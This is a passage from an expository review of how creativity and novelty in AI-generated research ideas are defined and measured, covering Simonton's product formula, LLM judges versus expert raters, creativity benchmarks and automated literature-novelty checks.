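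But the conclusion depends on including surprise in the definition. Many psychologists require only novelty and usefulness, so they could give the maximum score to an expert who reached a new result by applying what they already knew. Simonton prefers his own definition partly because of cases like special relativity. The Lorentz–FitzGerald contraction, proposed within classical physics, explained the Michelson–Morley experiment with equations equivalent to Einstein's, but Simonton counts Einstein's theory as more creative because it owed less to the expertise of the time.

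### Adding or multiplying?

Simonton multiplies the scores because he doesn't think one quality can make up for the complete absence of another. A wheel reinvented today would be useful but not new, and an aeroplane made of cinder blocks would be new but couldn't fly. Both score zero under multiplication, whereas both do well under addition. If three qualities are each scored from 0 to 1, an idea with two perfect scores and a zero adds up to 2, which beats the 1.8 of an idea that scores 0.6 on all three. Multiplying gives the first idea 0 and the second 0.216.

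*Using Computational Creativity to Guide Data-Intensive Scientific Discovery* (Grace and Maher, 2014) proposes a program that would search large datasets for scientific hypotheses and score them for novelty, value and surprise. The paper describes its target as the "union" of the three in one place and as their "intersection" in another, and leaves the rule for combining them to later work. The choice matters because a hypothesis that is new but neither valuable nor surprising would belong to the union but not to the intersection.

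Two researchers at New York University have made the most explicit case for multiplication. Yang and Tuzhilin (2026), in *Towards Defining, Measuring and Leveraging Creativity in AI Applications*, begin with eight postulates that they think any creativity score should satisfy:

- The score and its three components have upper limits.
- The score varies continuously with newness, value and surprise.
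- The score is positive if, and only if, newness, value and surprise are all positive.
- Newness is zero if the object is identical to something in the reference set, and positive otherwise.
- Newness and surprise are separable, meaning that neither implies the other.
- Newness and value are separable.
- Surprise and value are separable.
- A small change in newness can go with a large change in surprise, and the reverse.

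Requiring all three components to be positive rules out simply adding them. Yang and Tuzhilin give the example of a keyboard with its letters in a different order. It is new, and somebody may want it, but it surprises nobody, because everyone knows that letters can be rearranged. They therefore give it a creativity of zero, and they object to an earlier formula by Franceschelli and Musolesi that would add its newness and value. They illustrate the last postulate with a joke. "To be frank, I'd have to change my personality" is a dull remark, but replacing the last word with "name" makes it a pun.

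Their own formula is *C* = *N*^α · *V*^β · *S*^γ, where *V* is value and the exponents express how much each quality matters in a given field. If all the exponents are 1, this is Simonton's product. The postulates give a good reason not to add the raw scores, but they don't require this formula. Taking the lowest of the three scores, for example, also gives zero whenever a quality is missing. Yang and Tuzhilin accept that theirs is one of several possible formulas and plan to investigate whether there is a canonical one.

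Multiplying scores is also more like adding them than it looks. Taking logarithms gives log *C* = α log *N* + β log *V* + γ log *S*, so multiplying the scores amounts to adding them on a logarithmic scale. The two methods differ most when one of the scores is close to zero. In practice, a reinvention will differ slightly from every earlier version on record, so its newness score will be small but not zero. The size of the penalty then depends on the scale used for newness.

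Yang and Tuzhilin tested their formula on chess and paintings. For chess, they used a database of 94,565 games with expert comments on some moves. A move's newness was 1 if nobody had played it in the earlier games and 0 otherwise. Its surprise was its distance from the average of the moves that earlier players had made in the same position. They took its value from Stockfish, a strong chess program. To identify creative moves, they selected comments that used "creative" or similar words and used three LLMs to interpret what the experts had meant. This left 639 moves, of which 78 per cent counted as creative.

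The formula achieved an AUC of about 0.62 with exponents fitted to these labels, and a more flexible version reached 0.64. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen creative move scores higher than a randomly chosen uncreative one, so guessing would give 0.5. The result is only a modest improvement on chance, though Yang and Tuzhilin call it satisfactory for such a hard task. The value term is also questionable because they used Stockfish's number directly, which is positive when White is ahead and negative when Black is. A good move by Black can therefore have a negative value, which their definition does not allow.

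For paintings, value was the highest auction price, adjusted for inflation. Newness was the distance to the most similar earlier painting, and surprise was how improbable the painting was under a statistical model of earlier ones. There were no expert comments this time, so LLMs with a search engine wrote comments instead, and another program converted these into scores. The sample was 1,862 works by Käthe Kollwitz, Renoir and Picasso.

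The predictions were off by only about 0.03 on average. But the LLMs had described most of the paintings as creative, so a formula that gave them all nearly the same score might have done about as well. Yang and Tuzhilin also tried three ways of representing the images as numbers, and the basic formula's average error was the same to four decimal places each time. Newness and surprise both depend on the representation, so this suggests that neither term contributed much. Yang and Tuzhilin did not run an additive formula on the same data, so the case for multiplying still rests on the postulates.

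### Scoring research proposals by AI

In the Stanford study *Blind Variation, Selective Retention*, Xu, Zou and colleagues (2026) applied Simonton's formula to research ideas from LLMs. They theorized that a model given a detailed description of a problem would keep returning to familiar methods, and that a vaguer description would make it more creative. They used five models, including Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 12 tasks from biology, spacecraft navigation, machine learning and neuroscience. They collected 112 proposals for each combination of model, task and level of detail.

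A model first read a version of the task description, searched the literature, and proposed an idea based on a paper it had found. It then read the full task and wrote a program to carry out the idea. In one task, the program had to rank genes by how far their activity forms a spatial pattern across a slice of tissue. The vaguest version of that description referred only to samples on a two-dimensional lattice and features to rank, without mentioning genes or tissue.

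Xu and colleagues estimated the three quantities as follows:

- **For *p*,** an LLM sorted the *n* proposals into groups that expressed the same idea. If *g* proposals share an idea, then *p* = *g*/*n*. Since 1 − *p* would be close to 1 for most ideas, they replaced it with 1 − log *g* / log *n*.
- **For *u*,** they ran the program and divided its improvement over an existing baseline by the best improvement that any proposal achieved on that task. Programs that did worse than the baseline got zero.
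- **For *v*,** another LLM read the task, the source paper and the proposal, and estimated how strongly existing knowledge suggested that the idea would work.

These choices affect the scores considerably. An idea that appears 10 times among 112 proposals has an originality of 0.91 by Simonton's formula but 0.51 on the logarithmic scale. If it appeared 100 times among 1,120, *p* would be the same but the logarithmic score would fall to 0.34, so logarithmic scores from samples of different sizes are not comparable. The utility score depends on the best program so far, so a later record would lower the utility of every earlier proposal unless somebody fixed the scale in advance.

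The main comparison used five prompts for generating ideas. The Stanford method named a field and told the model to find one paper in it and transplant that paper's central mechanism. Xu and colleagues tried this with a vague description and with the full one. The other three prompts told the model to look for analogies, to search across different fields, or to find the papers it considered most helpful. In the table, creativity and utility are averages over the top 1 per cent of proposals by each measure, while originality and non-obviousness are averages over all proposals, so the creativity column is not the product of the other three. The ± figures are standard errors.

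| Method | Creativity (top 1%) | Utility (top 1%) | Originality (all) | Non-obviousness (all) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transplant, vague description | 0.530 ± 0.043 | 0.571 ± 0.041 | 0.955 ± 0.002 | 0.713 ± 0.012 |
| Transplant, full description | 0.462 ± 0.045 | 0.524 ± 0.043 | 0.926 ± 0.004 | 0.609 ± 0.015 |
| Analogies | 0.429 ± 0.049 | 0.508 ± 0.050 | 0.914 ± 0.007 | 0.492 ± 0.037 |
| Search across fields | 0.369 ± 0.052 | 0.531 ± 0.045 | 0.871 ± 0.012 | 0.263 ± 0.020 |
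| Free search | 0.117 ± 0.025 | 0.530 ± 0.050 | 0.598 ± 0.020 | 0.104 ± 0.015 |

The vague description did best in every column. Its creativity score is more than four times that of free search, but its advantage in utility is no larger than the standard errors. Nearly all the difference in creativity comes from originality and non-obviousness, the two terms that depend on an LLM's judgement. Most of the gain over free search also appears with the full description, so it comes from the instruction to transplant a mechanism, and withholding information adds less.

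Some of the ideas were strange and effective. When Xu and colleagues built their method into a longer automated search, one program for the gene task applied a technique that chemists use to find the easiest path between two molecular states. It scored 0.918, compared with 0.853 for the best existing method and 0.906 for the same search without their additions.

Originality in this study means rarity among the model's own outputs under the same prompt. As Xu and colleagues say, it does not mean novelty relative to the scientific literature. A textbook method that the model suggests only once in 112 attempts gets full marks for originality, while a brilliant and unprecedented idea that it proposes all 112 times gets zero for originality and therefore zero for creativity.

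This is a reasonable reading of Simonton's *p*, the probability that a particular creator produces an idea. But it's the wrong measure for a claim about what a system can do, because an insight scores lower the more reliably the system has it. A better *p* for that purpose would be the chance that informed people, or other systems, would have proposed the idea independently. Estimating it would require collecting their proposals before the idea became known.

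The study also compared the LLM judges with five PhD-level researchers. The researchers agreed with 84 per cent of the LLM's decisions to group two proposals together, but with only 73 per cent of its decisions to separate them. They saw about a quarter of the separated pairs as the same idea, so the LLM's grouping would make proposals seem rarer than they are. On non-obviousness, the correlation between human ratings and the LLM's scores was 0.56. Each researcher rated a different set of items, so these figures don't show how far the researchers would have agreed with one another.

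### Writing the definition down first

All these scores depend on choices that somebody could make after seeing the results: Ritchie's thresholds, the source of Simonton's *p*, Yang and Tuzhilin's exponents. Jordanous (2012), in *A Standardised Procedure for Evaluating Creative Systems*, set out a procedure, SPECS for short, that requires evaluators to make such choices openly. It has three steps:

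1. State what it means for the system to be creative, both in general and in its particular field.
2. Derive from that statement the standards that the system has to meet.
3. Test the system against each standard and report the results.

Jordanous was responding to a habit in her field, where researchers often described their programs as creative without testing whether they were. She also found that people had difficulty judging a program's creativity without a definition.

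To help with the first step, she looked for words that academic writing on creativity uses significantly more often than expected. She found 694 and grouped them into 14 components of creativity. She recommends these as a starting point, which evaluators can adapt to what matters in their field. Unlike Ritchie, she doesn't limit the evidence to finished products, because she thinks evaluators who ignore the process can miss crucial signs of creativity.

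Jordanous tried the SPECS procedure on four programs that improvise music: GAmprovising, GenJam, Impro-Visor and Voyager. GenJam was rated the most creative. Opinion surveys and older methods, including Ritchie's criteria, gave fairly similar comparisons, but she learned more from SPECS about what each program did well or badly. In her thesis, *Evaluating Computational Creativity* (2012), she also used SPECS to record first impressions of five systems from a 2011 conference. These systems made collages, poems, images, stories and soundtracks.

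SPECS could be combined with Simonton's formula by defining creativity as the product of the formula's three terms. The standards would specify who estimates *p* and *v*, what they may read beforehand, how to measure *u*, and the pass mark. One judge might still put *p* at 0.05 and another at 0.5, but they would know that they disagreed about an estimate, not about what creativity is. The LessWrong participants who argued about Wyeth's examples in 2025 often couldn't tell which kind of disagreement they were having.

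SPECS doesn't guarantee a good definition. Evaluators choose their own, so two teams could follow the procedure correctly and reach opposite verdicts on the same system. A developer who knows what a program does well could also write a definition that favours it. To prevent this, someone else would have to write the definition and publish it before anyone had seen the program's output.

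## Do judges and metrics agree about what is novel?

People or programs may reach different verdicts about creativity even when they apply the same carefully written definition. Psychologists have long used a method that doesn't require a definition, the Consensual Assessment Technique, which Teresa Amabile introduced in 1982. Experts in a field independently rate a set of products, such as poems or collages, for creativity. Nobody tells them what creativity is, and they compare the products with one another rather than with an absolute standard. If their ratings agree well enough, the average is used as the product's creativity score. Singla, Ravichander and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Co-Creativity*, describe the technique as an alternative to scoring novelty, value and surprise separately, since human raters may agree poorly about those.

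A panel's average rating can be reliable even when its members agree only weakly. If any two judges' ratings correlate at *r*, the reliability of the average of *k* judges is *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). With *r* = 0.3, ten judges reach 0.81, so their averages would correlate at about 0.81 with those of a second panel of ten. But one judge's rating is still a poor predictor of another's, and a reported AI insight rarely gets ten independent judges. The technique also ranks products without setting a threshold they must meet. Because the judges compare products with one another, the same idea can get a higher rating in a weak set than in a strong one.

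### Experts rating research ideas

In 2024 Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford asked 49 natural language processing researchers to write one research idea each, while a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated ideas on the same topics. An LLM rewrote all the ideas in a uniform style, and 79 researchers reviewed them without knowing their source. The reviewers gave the AI ideas about 5.6 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas about 4.8. A DeepLearning.AI news item about the study, *When LLMs Propose Research Ideas*, called the model's proposals competitive.

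But the reviewers hardly agreed with one another. When Si and colleagues used half of the reviewers to pick the best and worst quarters of the ideas, the other half agreed with them only 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Averaging hundreds of reviews can show that one group of ideas seems more novel than another, but the verdict on any single idea is little better than chance.

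In a follow-up study in 2025, Si and colleagues randomly assigned ideas to 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying one out and wrote a short paper about it. When reviewers rated the papers, the scores of the AI ideas fell significantly more than those of the human ideas, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures. The novelty scores fell too, which is odd, because carrying out an idea doesn't change the earlier literature. Reviewers who rate a proposal's novelty are probably also guessing what the idea will lead to, and their rating changes once they see the results. This makes novelty ratings of proposals a poor criterion by the test of constancy over time.

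*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 AI research proposals with papers published in the same four fields in 2026. Six models wrote the proposals after reading each field's literature up to 2025. The proposals took up the same tasks and methods as the papers but rarely the same concrete approaches. In blinded reviews, experts rated the proposals below the papers. The gap was smallest for presentation and largest for expected success. Proposals that matched no human paper did worst, and the study concludes that they were probably weak ideas, not opportunities that everyone had missed.

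That explanation is more likely, but ratings of expected success can't establish it. In Simonton's formula, an idea that experts expect to fail gets a high score for surprise if it works. A bad idea and a brilliant one can therefore get the same low rating before anyone has tried them.

### Does discussion help?

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tried to get better agreement by letting experts talk to each other. They asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 research proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Four researchers scored each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The scores were for overall quality, so the study bears on novelty only indirectly. Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing one researcher's preference between two proposals with the preferences of the two researchers in the other pair.

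Before the discussions, these preferences matched 53 per cent of the time. Afterwards, they matched in 49 per cent of all 353 comparisons, but in 68 per cent of the 65 where the researcher was strongly confident. The discussions did not increase agreement overall, but they seem to have helped researchers recognise the cases on which others would agree with them.

Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals for the benchmark. In each pair, a strongly confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. They estimate that other researchers agree with these labels 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60 per cent of the labels, with a margin of error of about ten points either way, which is barely better than chance. Changing the order of the two proposals moved some models' probabilities by up to 25 percentage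 points.

The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 was right on 69 per cent of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Together with its overall score, this implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question.

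A reader of *TASTE* on LessWrong doubted that either the researchers or the models had enough resources to give a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes for 15 proposals before the discussions, or six minutes each, and more time might have raised their agreement. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models at other kinds of work. Baig and colleagues still think future models could close the gap.

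### Can an LLM recognise a novel question?

Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, separated novelty from feasibility by looking only at research questions, which an expert can assess without judging a method. To build their benchmark, RQ-Bench, they used LLMs to reconstruct 1,434 questions that 746 recent computer science papers had addressed. Six LLMs then read the earlier work that had influenced each paper and wrote five questions of their own.

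Two of the six, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, also served as judges. They scored each question from 0 to 3 for non-obviousness, among other qualities. In standalone scoring the judge saw one question at a time, and in comparative scoring it saw the authors' question beside the five generated ones. Both judges scored GPT-5.5's best question above the authors' in 27 per cent of cases under standalone scoring and 49 per cent under comparative. The questions were the same, so verdicts based on such win rates would depend on the format.

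In 50 cases, two human experts then compared the authors' question with the best of GPT-5.5's five, without knowing which was which. The table shows which question each judge found less obvious.

| Judge | GPT-5.5's question | Authors' question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

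The experts agreed with each other in 60 per cent of cases, and the LLMs agreed with the experts in 22 to 40 per cent. Two judges who both favour the authors will often agree by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is (*o* − *e*)/(1 − *e*), where *o* is the observed agreement and *e* is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each judge gives each verdict. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

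If ties count as a third verdict, the two experts would agree in 49 per cent of cases by chance, so their kappa is only about 0.21. Kappa between an expert and an LLM is 0.03 to 0.06, so the LLMs' verdicts carried almost no information about which particular questions the experts would prefer. The two LLMs reached only about 0.09 with each other. The LLMs and the experts seem to have been responding to different things. They did not hold opposite views of the same quality, so reversing the LLMs' verdicts would not reproduce the experts'.

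Both sides of the comparison had an advantage. GPT-5.5 had five attempts, and if all six questions were equally good and ties were impossible, the best of its five would win five times out of six. The authors' questions came from highly cited papers, and an LLM worded them with knowledge of what the papers went on to contribute, so the experts' preference for them doesn't show that researchers usually ask better questions than GPT-5.5. It does show that the LLM judges' high novelty scores were not a substitute for an expert's opinion.

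The experts complained that many of the generated questions were narrow and tied too closely to one earlier paper. When Sinhahajari and colleagues asked the LLMs to judge this, the LLMs rated the authors' questions as less tied to a source in 82 to 90 per cent of the 50 cases. These verdicts matched Expert 1's view of non-obviousness 72 to 76 per cent of the time, which the researchers consider strong agreement. But Expert 1 preferred the authors' question 78 per cent of the time, so a judge who always chose the authors' question would have matched Expert 1 slightly more often.

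A second experiment is more convincing. When the researchers removed some restrictions from the prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote broader questions, and its average originality score from the Gemini judge fell from 2.39 to 1.90. The judge had apparently been counting narrowness as novelty. Measuring the distance between texts would not have revealed the problem. When the researchers converted the questions to numerical representations of meaning, the authors' questions were closer to the earlier papers than the generated questions were.

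LLM judges are sometimes closer to human ones than this. In the study by Xu and colleagues, the LLM's ratings of non-obviousness followed the researchers' moderately well. Anyone who uses an LLM judge has to check it against experts on the same kind of material, because agreement on one kind doesn't ensure agreement on another.

### Four metrics and three domains

Automatic metrics at least give the same answer every time to anyone who uses the same settings. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, tested whether four common measures could tell creative texts from uncreative ones:

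- **The Creativity Index** measures how much of a text consists of word sequences that do not appear in a large collection of web pages.
- **Perplexity** measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. It is exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *pᵢ*), where *pᵢ* is the probability that the model gave to the *i*-th of *N* words.
- **Syntactic templates** are common patterns of parts of speech, such as article, noun, verb. A text that uses fewer of them counts as more original.
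- **An LLM judge**, in this case Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scores the text against a written rubric.

They tried the measures on film plots by people and by LLMs, on unconventional and conventional solutions to practical problems, and on machine learning papers that a conference had accepted or rejected. They matched accepted and rejected papers on reviewers' scores for soundness and presentation, so that the remaining difference would mostly reflect the ideas. The table gives the average for the creative texts first, then for the uncreative texts.

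| Measure | Film plots | Solutions | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity Index (higher is more creative) | 0.72 / 0.53 | 0.76 / 0.75 | 0.71 / 0.71 |
| Perplexity (higher) | 7.03 / 7.36 | 13.98 / 14.11 | 8.62 / 8.50 |
| Texts with a common template (lower) | 77% / 97% | 39% / 32% | 55% / 63% |
| LLM judge (higher) | 2.69 / 2.02 | 3.02 / 2.60 | 2.84 / 2.85 |

No measure worked in all three domains. The Creativity Index clearly separated more novel plots from less novel ones, but it failed to do so for solutions or papers, because a new idea can be expressed in ordinary words. Perplexity ranked less novel plots and solutions above more novel ones, and templates did the same for solutions.

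Even the success with film plots is weaker evidence than it seems. Lu and colleagues labelled every human plot creative and every LLM plot uncreative, because earlier research had found the LLM plots less varied. A measure can therefore do well by detecting which plots an LLM wrote. The labels are also imperfect overall, since human annotators who compared pairs of texts agreed with them only 73 per cent of the time.

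The LLM judge had the best record, but its ratings of the papers' contribution had a correlation of only 0.16 with those of the conference's reviewers. It also gave contradictory verdicts on about 20 per cent of the solutions when the question was changed from whether a solution was conventional to whether it was unconventional. The judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, is now an old model, but the judges in RQ-Bench were from 2026 and had similar problems.

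### One general factor

Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *AGC-Bench*, reached a conclusion that looks incompatible with this. They ran 83 LLMs on 67 published tests of creativity in six domains: brainstorming, problem solving, science and engineering, stories, figurative language, and humour. Models that did well in one domain nearly always did well in the others.

Beaty and colleagues measured this with factor analysis, a method for finding a few hidden quantities that would explain why scores rise and fall together. Each model had six scores, one per domain. A single factor accounted for 81.5 per cent of the variance in the standardised scores, and no other factor accounted for more than about 8 per cent. They call this factor *c*, by analogy with *g*, the general factor that psychologists find in human intelligence tests.

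Their overall creativity score had a rank correlation of 0.55 with a test of abstract reasoning and 0.62 with a test of general knowledge, so it is related to both but not the same as either, though noise in the tests may account for some of the separation. In a smaller set of five tasks, telling models to "be creative" raised their scores about four times as much as turning on their reasoning mode did, relative to how much the models varied in their response. This is some evidence that the tasks measure creativity and not just general ability. But the score on those tasks rewards novelty and diversity of wording, so a model told to be creative may raise its score simply by using more unusual words.

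The two studies can both be right. Lu and colleagues tested whether a measure can sort individual texts, while Beaty and colleagues tested whether models keep the same order when scores are averaged over thousands of responses. Averaging reduces random error, so a measure that misjudges many individual texts may still rank models correctly. By the formula for panels of judges, if models' scores on any two items correlate at only 0.16, the average over 50 items has a reliability of about 0.9.

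However, averaging doesn't remove an error that always goes in the same direction. If LLM judges generally like narrow questions, a model that writes narrow questions will score well however many it writes. Beaty and colleagues corrected for some judges being stricter than others, but this doesn't correct for a preference that all the judges share. A single factor also appeared in the tests scored by formula alone, which is reassuring. But the 83 models included small and large ones released over about two years, and across such a range almost any two abilities will correlate.

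In *Evaluating LLM Creativity through Long-Tail Performance*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) define creativity as novelty times quality, and propose that creativity tests all measure how well a model performs where the question or the answer is rare. They checked this on 15 benchmarks with 26 models. They counted a text as rarer when more of its four-word sequences were missing from the Pile, a large collection of text used to train LLMs. The creativity tests did contain rarer questions or answers than ordinary tests of writing, mathematics and question answering. This explains how such different tests could rank models similarly. But the Creativity Index also measures rare word sequences, and it didn't distinguish accepted papers from rejected ones. So the tests may have only unusual wording in common, rather than new ideas.

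The general factor, *c*, is also limited as evidence of insight because it leaves out transformational creativity, the kind people rank highest. Beaty and colleagues say this kind is harder to assess, and their tests don't cover it. Singla and colleagues make a similar criticism of recent benchmarks in general. A high *c* is good evidence that a model will do well on similar creativity tests, but not that it could have produced a transformational idea such as the ring structure of benzene.

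### Does a rating mean the same for human and AI work?

Suppose that the expected rating of a piece of work is *a* + *bθ*, where *θ* is how creative the work really is. A rating has measurement invariance between humans and AI if *a* and *b* are the same for both. Otherwise, two equally creative pieces of work can get different ratings because of who produced them. This is normally hard to check because nobody can observe *θ*, but experimenters can show people the same work under different labels. Since *θ* is then the same, any difference in the ratings must come from the label.

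Horton, White and Iyengar found in 2023 that people valued the same art less when they believed an AI had made it. In the same year, Magni, Park and Chao reported that people also rated work as less creative when they attributed it to an AI, partly because they thought an AI puts in less effort. In 2025, Wouter Haverals and Meredith Martin showed 556 people and 13 LLMs passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which tells one trivial story in 99 ways, and GPT-4's attempts at the same exercises. The passages had true authorship labels, false ones or none. Attributing a passage to a human raised its appeal by about 14 percentage points among people and about 34 among the LLMs.

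These experiments concern art and writing, and most participants were not experts, so the size of the penalty may be different for mathematicians reading a proof. But people who judge an AI discovery after reading the announcement may still be biased in the same direction. Replacing human judges with LLMs would not remove the bias, and in this case would have made it worse.

Hiding the labels removes the penalty only if the judges can't guess them. Si and colleagues therefore put every idea into the same style. The experts in RQ-Bench noticed that many generated questions imitated the form of a gap in the literature. A reader who associates that form with LLMs may recognise the source without a label.

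Blinding also can't help if the test works differently for people and LLMs. In the Alternative Uses Task, people think of as many uses as they can for a common object such as a brick. Lu and colleagues point out that the number of answers is much less informative about an LLM than about a person, because an LLM can easily produce a long list. Singla and colleagues add that nobody has validated such human tests for AI models, so a high score may not mean that the model is creative.

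Beaty and colleagues come closest to testing this. They analysed valid responses from 201 people and 80 LLMs to the same five tasks, which included metaphors, short stories and design problems. The best person beat the best LLM. Scores on different tasks correlated significantly more strongly among LLMs than among people. So if a person and an LLM get the same high score for metaphors, the LLM is more likely than the person to do well at design problems too.

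## New compared with what?

Two judges can agree on what an idea says and still disagree about whether it is new, because they compare it with different earlier work. The earlier work that somebody compares an idea with is its reference set. People who judge AI systems have used four:

| Reference set | What "new" means | Can an outsider inspect it? |
|---|---|---|
| The system's own earlier outputs | The system has not produced the idea before | Yes, if somebody keeps and releases the records |
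| The system's training data | The system did not read the idea in training | Rarely, because most developers don't publish the data |
| The published record | No publication contains the idea | Yes, but nobody can read all of it |
| Everything anyone knows | Nobody has had the idea before | No, because some of it is in drawers and in people's heads |

P-creativity requires an idea to be new to the system, so both its training data and its own earlier attempts matter, since it may know the idea from either. H-creativity requires that nobody has had the idea before. Nobody can search every idea people have had, so people search the published record instead.

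If somebody finds an earlier paper that really contains an idea, the idea is old, and adding more works to the reference set cannot change that. Calling an idea new only means that nobody has found such a paper yet. A criterion that uses the word "new" should therefore require a date and a description of the search.

A criterion for novelty should also say what it means for a work to contain an idea. King describes Swanson's link between fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome as already implicit in the literature. If implicit ideas counted as old, no theorem could be new, because every theorem follows from published axioms. It is more practical to count only what a work states, and to ask separately how easily people could have worked out the rest.

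### The system's own earlier attempts

Bhushan, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured P-creativity and H-creativity separately in *Can LLM Agents Discover?*, using a different reference set for each. They tested LLM agents on ten past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate machine learning model for a given task. The tasks included recognising diseased cassava leaves in photographs and grading school essays. Each agent was an LLM with software that let it write a program, run it, look at the score and try again. It had eight hours and at most ten attempts per run.

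For P-creativity, the researchers compared each attempt with the earlier attempts in the same run. Three annotators labelled 300 attempts on a scale from 0 (routine) to 4 (transformational). Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.724, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. GPT-5 scored the same attempts with the same instructions, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.732 with the human labels. The best measure of distance between texts had a correlation of 0.637 with those labels.

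This is much better agreement than researchers usually get about novelty, probably in part because the reference set was small. An annotator only had to compare an attempt with a few others and could read them all. The instructions also gave examples for every point on the scale.

However, these scores probably don't measure what Boden meant by P-creativity. An LLM has already been trained on a great deal of text before its first attempt. The instructions for the GPT-5 judge give replacing a convolutional network with a transformer as an example of a transformational step, but both are common types of neural network covered in recent textbooks. An agent that tried one textbook method after another would get high scores without having any idea that was new to it. Bhushan and colleagues define P-creativity as novelty relative to the system's "prior knowledge and experience", but they measured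 variety within a run.

Their results also show the difference. In Boden's theory, every H-creative idea is also P-creative, but GPT-5's H-creativity scores rose as the runs went on while its P-creativity scores fell. An agent that finds an unusual approach and spends its remaining attempts adjusting it will produce this pattern. In one of the cassava runs, GPT-5 reached the maximum H-creativity score on its fourth attempt, then refined the same approach until its P-creativity score was zero. Its accuracy stayed the same for six attempts in a row.

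For H-creativity, the reference set was all the public notebooks (documents sharing code and notes) that people had submitted to the competition, between 877 and 3,747 per task. Software selected the notebooks most similar to the agent's solution, and GPT-5 scored the solution from 0 to 4 against them. An aspect of the solution, such as its core algorithm, counted as different only if it differed from every selected notebook. The researchers scored medal-winning human notebooks the same way, but compared each only with earlier notebooks.

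GPT-5 averaged 1.42 for novelty, against 0.74 for gold medallists, 0.52 for silver and 0.29 for bronze. Yet only 21 per cent of its runs performed well enough for any medal. Qwen3-32B, a smaller model, scored about the same for novelty as the gold medallists and won fewer medals than GPT-5.

There are three reasons not to conclude that GPT-5 is more inventive than a gold medallist. The medal-winning notebooks date from after the competitions closed, when their writers could see which methods had won and had good reason to reuse them. The reference set contains only solutions to the same task, so a standard method that nobody tried on cassava leaves counts as new to history. The researchers also checked GPT-5's scores for P-creativity against human labels, but not its scores for H-creativity.

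The researchers also scored programs that agents had written for a different competition. These averaged 2.39, well above anything the agents achieved on the intended task. Bhushan and colleagues find this reassuring because it suggests that GPT-5's solutions weren't merely random departures from what people do. But it also means that a program can get a high novelty score by solving the wrong problem. This kind of score is useless as a criterion without a separate test of value, which the study does provide.

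### What the model has already read

P-creativity is hard to measure properly, even for a developer who has the training data. A proof may have been in the data without the model retaining any of it, or the model may have learned the key step from a text that looks quite different.

Researchers can sometimes avoid the problem by testing a model on a result that appeared after its training cutoff. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test involving gradient descent, a method used to look for the lowest point of a function by repeatedly stepping downhill. A recent paper had examined how large the steps can be while guaranteeing that no step brings a bigger improvement than the one before. The answer depends on *L*, a number that limits how fast the slope can change. The first version of the paper proved that the guarantee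 holds for steps of up to 1/*L* and is impossible beyond 1.75/*L*. The second version proved that it holds all the way up to 1.75/*L*.

Sébastien Bubeck gave GPT-5 Pro only the first version and asked it to improve the result. The model proved that steps of up to 1.5/*L* are safe. Bubeck checked the proof, found no sign in the model's reasoning that it had searched the web, and noted that its argument was quite different from the one in the second version. The result was not H-creative, because the human authors already had a stronger one. But it is good evidence of P-creativity, stronger than variety within a run can provide.

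The model did have help, since the first version told it which question to ask and roughly where the answer lay. Another case in the same collection shows how much this help can matter. The physicist Alex Lupsasca asked GPT-5 Pro for the symmetries of an equation that describes waves around a rotating black hole. Lupsasca had recently worked them out, but the model didn't have access to that work. It wrongly answered that there were none. Lupsasca then asked about the simpler flat-space version of the equation, which the model solved. When Lupsasca repeated the original question, the model found the right answer. Someone who didn't know the symmetries existed might have believed the first reply. The reference set for P-creativity therefore has to include the prompts and any accompanying files, as well as the training data.

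### Searching the literature automatically

Systems that generate research ideas usually check whether an idea is new before they spend computing time on it. In a typical check, an LLM writes search queries, a search engine returns the abstracts of similar papers, and an LLM decides whether any of them is too close. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, compared seven existing checks with one of their own, ClaimNov. The existing checks differ mainly in what they consider too close:

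- **AI Scientist**, a system that automates machine learning research, searches for up to ten rounds. If it hasn't reached a decision by then, it treats the idea as old.
- **The filter from the 2024 study by Si and colleagues** goes through the closest papers one at a time, and rejects the idea if any of them has the same problem and the same approach.
- **CoI-Agent** rejects an idea only if it nearly duplicates a paper.
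- **AutoResearchClaw** compares keywords and titles without using an LLM.

A good check has to reject old ideas and keep new ones, so Liu and colleagues needed examples of both. For the old ideas, they took papers from a 2026 machine learning conference that appeared after the LLM judge's training cutoff. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote each paper as four research proposals, disguised to different degrees. The mildest disguise only changed "we did" to "we will". The most severe started from a different theoretical motivation, omitted all names and numbers, and reordered the contributions. This gave 380 proposals from 95 papers. Each check received a proposal and a list of up to 20 earlier papers that included the original. The researchers then removed the original from the list, which made the proposal new relative to that list, and ran the check again.

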